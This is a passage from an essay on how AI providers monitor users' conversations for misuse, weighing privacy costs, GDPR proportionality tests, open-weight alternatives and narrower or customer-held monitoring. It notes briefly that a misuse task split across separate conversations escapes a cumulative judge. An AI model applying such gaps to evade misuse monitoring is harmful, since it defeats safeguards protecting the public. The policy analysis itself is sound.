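Monitoring can also grow beyond its original purpose. A company that stores conversations to catch hackers may later use the records to protect its staff, enforce regional restrictions or stop competitors from copying its model. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. That is broader than its emergency disclosure policy, which Tech Times UK describes as covering imminent physical harm or death.

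Boguslaw sees this growth in Anthropic's physical security work. Its security team tracks "persons of interest" over time, and a job advertisement lists activism alongside terrorism and crime as subjects for an analyst to investigate. He calls the approach "pre-crime". But most of his evidence concerns protests and alerts from an outside contractor, and it doesn't show that Anthropic searches Claude conversations for activists. The worry is that Anthropic could do this and users would have no way of knowing.

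OpenAI's reporting rules show how outside pressure can expand monitoring. The public blames a company for failing to report an attack but rarely hears about needless police visits, so each attack adds pressure to lower the threshold for reporting users to the police.

### Models that nobody monitors

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider sees the requests. A company that hosts such a model for customers has to decide whether to monitor their use. Brinsa notes that Meta makes developers who use its Llama 4 Maverick model responsible for reducing the risks of their own products. Those developers therefore determine whether anyone reads threats sent to their products, including outside working hours.

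If misusers move to open models, monitoring a hosted model burdens honest users and prevents only misuse that the best open models can't yet support. Delaying that misuse can still be valuable, for instance if it gives software companies time to fix weaknesses before more attackers can find them.

Some misusers keep using monitored models, however. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude although it had the skill to run its own models, and Van Rootselaar came back to ChatGPT after a ban. People may prefer the most capable model, or the one they know. Monitoring is therefore likely to catch some misusers even when alternatives exist, but it will tend to miss the most careful ones, who have the most reason to leave. Displacement also harms honest users, such as the specialists who left after mistaken bans.

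### The tests in European law

European data-protection law sets tests much like the third and fourth premises. A company that monitors for misuse will often rely on Article 6(1)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows it to process personal data for a legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data-protection authorities, applied this rule to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not override it. The Board gives better threat detection in an information system as an example of an interest that may qualify. The processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

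Many chatbot conversations mention health, religion or sex. Article 9 of the GDPR protects such information more strictly, and a legitimate interest alone doesn't justify processing it. A company also needs one of the exceptions listed in the article, which may be hard to meet if it monitors every conversation.

The leading case on proportionality is Digital Rights Ireland. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. It did so partly because the directive covered people with no connection, even an indirect one, to serious crime. The ruling doesn't apply directly to AI companies, which choose to keep their records. But the directive covered only details such as who had contacted whom, whereas an AI company stores what people wrote, so the objection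 to keeping everyone's records because a few people are dangerous applies at least as strongly.

Willing reports that banks, health providers and law firms could not use Anthropic's models because storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. That overstates what the GDPR forbids, since it protects personal data rather than business secrets and permits storage that has a legal basis. Many of these customers' difficulties probably came from their contracts and industry rules.

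### Less intrusive measures

The simplest alternative to monitoring is to refuse more requests. Anthropic now restricts many dual-use biology questions (those useful for both medicine and weapons) on models such as Fable 5. This requires no record of anyone's conversations, but it also means refusing biologists' legitimate questions. Trusted access and identity checks reduce these refusals for people who qualify, and a cumulative judge can catch tasks split within one conversation without storing anything. None of these measures can detect a task that someone spreads over separate conversations using questions the model still answers.

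Letting customers hold the records themselves comes closest to doing the same job with less intrusion. Anthropic developed its planned system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and their own staff review the flags. If this works as well as Anthropic expects, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic needs to hold those customers' conversations itself. The arrangement can help a company catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen login. It would be of little use if the company itself were misusing the model, because the company's own staff would be reviewing the flags.

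Ordinary users don't have this option because they have no cloud account to hold the records, have no security team to review the flags, and can't bargain with a provider as a bank can. Anthropic left its consumer plans out of the 30-day rule because it already stored those conversations. So the fourth premise is weakest for the customers who have won the most privacy and stronger for consumers, mainly because nobody has yet built consumers an alternative.

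### Biology and hacking, or everything

A provider could also limit what it looks for. Anthropic plans to do this for business customers by concentrating on hacking, biological weapons and stolen logins. Its investigators cover a wider range of misuse, and the seven areas in its September 2026 report include influence operations, surveillance and fraud.

Under narrow monitoring, software still scans every conversation to find the ones about biology or hacking, but the provider stores less and staff are allowed to read less. If 2% of conversations concerned these subjects, the provider would keep 20,000 out of every million, and more of its flags would be right because misuse would be more common among them. But a biological plot might include questions about shipping or second-hand equipment, which a narrow monitor would discard. Biologists and security researchers would also be watched much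 more closely than everyone else.

Monitoring everything would catch more everyday fraud and deception. A monitor for biology and hacking would have missed the network of fake dating profiles. But operations like that one need many accounts, and a provider can often find them through payment details, resellers and traffic patterns, without a long record of what people wrote. These signals are less intrusive and already work reasonably well against large campaigns. They would miss a lone fraudster who asks only four questions, but he would do much less harm than a biological attack, so it is harder to justify keeping everyone's conversations to find him.

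Recent laws require AI developers to give some attention to misuse but do not prescribe a method. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code agree to monitor their models after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists such monitoring as a source for its risk assessments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

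Neither law requires companies to store every conversation or sets a period for doing so. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but not to search for it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained after Anthropic's September report that the public was relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction "voluntarily". The companies also largely decide for themselves how much of ordinary users' conversations to keep for that purpose.
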